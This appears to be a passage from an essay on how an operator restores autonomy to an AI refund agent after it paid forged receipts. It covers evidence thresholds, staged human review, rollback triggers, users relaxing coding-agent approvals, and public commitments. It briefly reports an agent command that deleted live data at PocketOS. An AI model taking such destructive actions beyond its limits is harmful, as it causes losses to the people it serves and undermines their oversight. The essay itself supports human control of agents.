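The shop wants to return claims between $100 and $500 to its agent, so it needs evidence about claims in that range. A long clean record on $30 refunds would mostly be evidence about other cases, as Doctronic's original 250 prescriptions were. The clerks already decide every claim between $100 and $500, so the shop can compare their decisions with the ones the agent would have made and investigate any disagreement.

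An error rate of 1% would justify going back to the $500 limit. To show that the rate is below that, the shop needs about 300 decisions without an error, or 375 to allow for the false claims its clerks miss. At 300 claims a month, collecting 375 would take five or six weeks. Once the shop moves to checking a random 20 refunds a week, it would take more than four months, so it makes sense to collect the evidence before loosening the limit.

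None of this is much evidence about whether the check would catch the next forger. Before loosening its rules, the shop therefore also needs to fix the weakness that let forged receipts through, including the gap its November tests found with altered receipt numbers. An outsider should then try to get past the check.

| Stage | The agent may pay alone | What clerks check | Condition for moving on |
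|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims under $100 | Every larger claim, before payment | 375 clean decisions on claims from $100 to $500, and an outside tester fails to get a forged receipt through |
| 2 | Claims up to $500, within a daily total | Every refund of $100 or more, the day after payment | Another 375 clean decisions |
| 3 | Claims up to $500, within a daily total | 20 random refunds a week | None |

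The daily total is important at the second stage because it is the only limit on losses from false refunds. By the time a clerk finds one the next day, the money is probably gone, whereas a physician who finds a poor choice of acne cream a week later can usually still change the treatment.

The shop also has to decide what sends the agent back to the first stage. A single new error is a poor trigger, because even if the agent's true error rate is only 1%, a weekly sample of 20 will contain at least one error about 18% of the time. The limit would drop back every five or six weeks by chance, and clerks and customers would soon stop taking the changes seriously. If the trigger is two errors in the same sample, a false alarm comes about once in 59 weeks, while an agent whose error rate has risen to 5% will set it off within about four weeks on average.

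A refund paid on a reused or altered receipt is different, because it shows that the original problem has come back. A single one should be enough to lower the limit. The payment system should do this as soon as a clerk records the error, so that the shop doesn't keep losing money while its managers arrange a meeting. The managers can look for the cause afterwards, but they should find it before they let the agent start again.

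### When users loosen the rules themselves

People who work with coding agents often give them more freedom without following a schedule. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let it run without approval about twice as often as new users. The change took around 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%.

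Anthropic interprets the pattern as "a steady accumulation of trust". It also points out that its product asks for approval of each action by default, so some people may just be changing a setting they never liked. The comparison could also be misleading if users who suffered a serious error early on left before their 750th session. The experienced group would then consist largely of people who had been lucky or careful.

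Anthropic suggests that users give its models less independence than the models can handle. That would put users on the low-trust side of the curve drawn by Stevens and colleagues. The claim may be true of ordinary programming tasks, but Anthropic sells the agent, and its figures measure only how much independence users allowed.

Familiarity is also a weaker basis for trust than checked decisions. A developer can run hundreds of sessions without the agent coming near a command like the one that deleted live data at PocketOS. Those sessions are good evidence of how the agent edits code in a test environment, but almost no evidence of how it handles deletions. Even so, developers at a company that has just tightened its rules may switch off the new approval step after a few uneventful weeks. To keep its limits in place until the conditions for removing them are met, the company has to enforce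 them in settings that individual users can't change.

### Keeping the promise made after the error

If the shop raises its limit back to $500 in March and tells nobody, customers and owners may feel that it has broken its word, even though it never said how long the $100 limit it announced would last. Nissan's suppliers felt this way even though Nissan had explicitly stopped promising to share its prosperity. In the experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan, trust also fell sharply once a partner gave up a binding contract.

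The greater danger comes with the next error. If a forged $450 claim gets through in April, customers will learn that the agent has failed again and that the protection they had heard about was gone. The failure suggests incompetence, but the missing protection looks like deception, which makes trust harder to repair.

Announcing the looser rules would remind customers of an episode most will have forgotten by March, and would tell forgers that larger claims now go through automatically. But keeping quiet relies on nobody noticing, and the shop's own clerks would notice on the first day. Siemens relaxed its rules openly enough for newspapers to report it, and outsiders' trust seems to have survived.

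The shop would do better to announce its conditions for raising the limit while the limit is still in force. It could promise to keep the $100 limit until an auditor has confirmed a set number of correct decisions, and to restore it if a reused receipt gets through again. Raising the limit then fulfils the commitment instead of breaking it. Announcing the conditions early also requires the shop to choose its standard of evidence before the cost of reviewing claims makes it impatient.

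On the first Monday morning, the shop doesn't yet know what went wrong, so it can't state the conditions for lifting the limit. It should say that the limit is temporary and that the conditions will follow. Once it has a diagnosis, it can put the conditions in the change record, leaving the details of the receipt test to the auditor so that forgers can't study them. The shop should write that it may raise the limit when it meets the conditions, not that it must, in case it learns something worrying in the meantime.

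The conditions for loosening a rule sometimes turn out to be badly chosen, as Utah found with Doctronic. An operator should lose little trust by tightening them openly before the system has met them. Relaxing them just as the system is about to fail them risks losing more, so an operator should do that only if someone independent agrees. An operator that has concealed an error, as Cruise did, needs someone independent involved from the start, because few people will believe its count of error-free decisions unless someone else did the counting.
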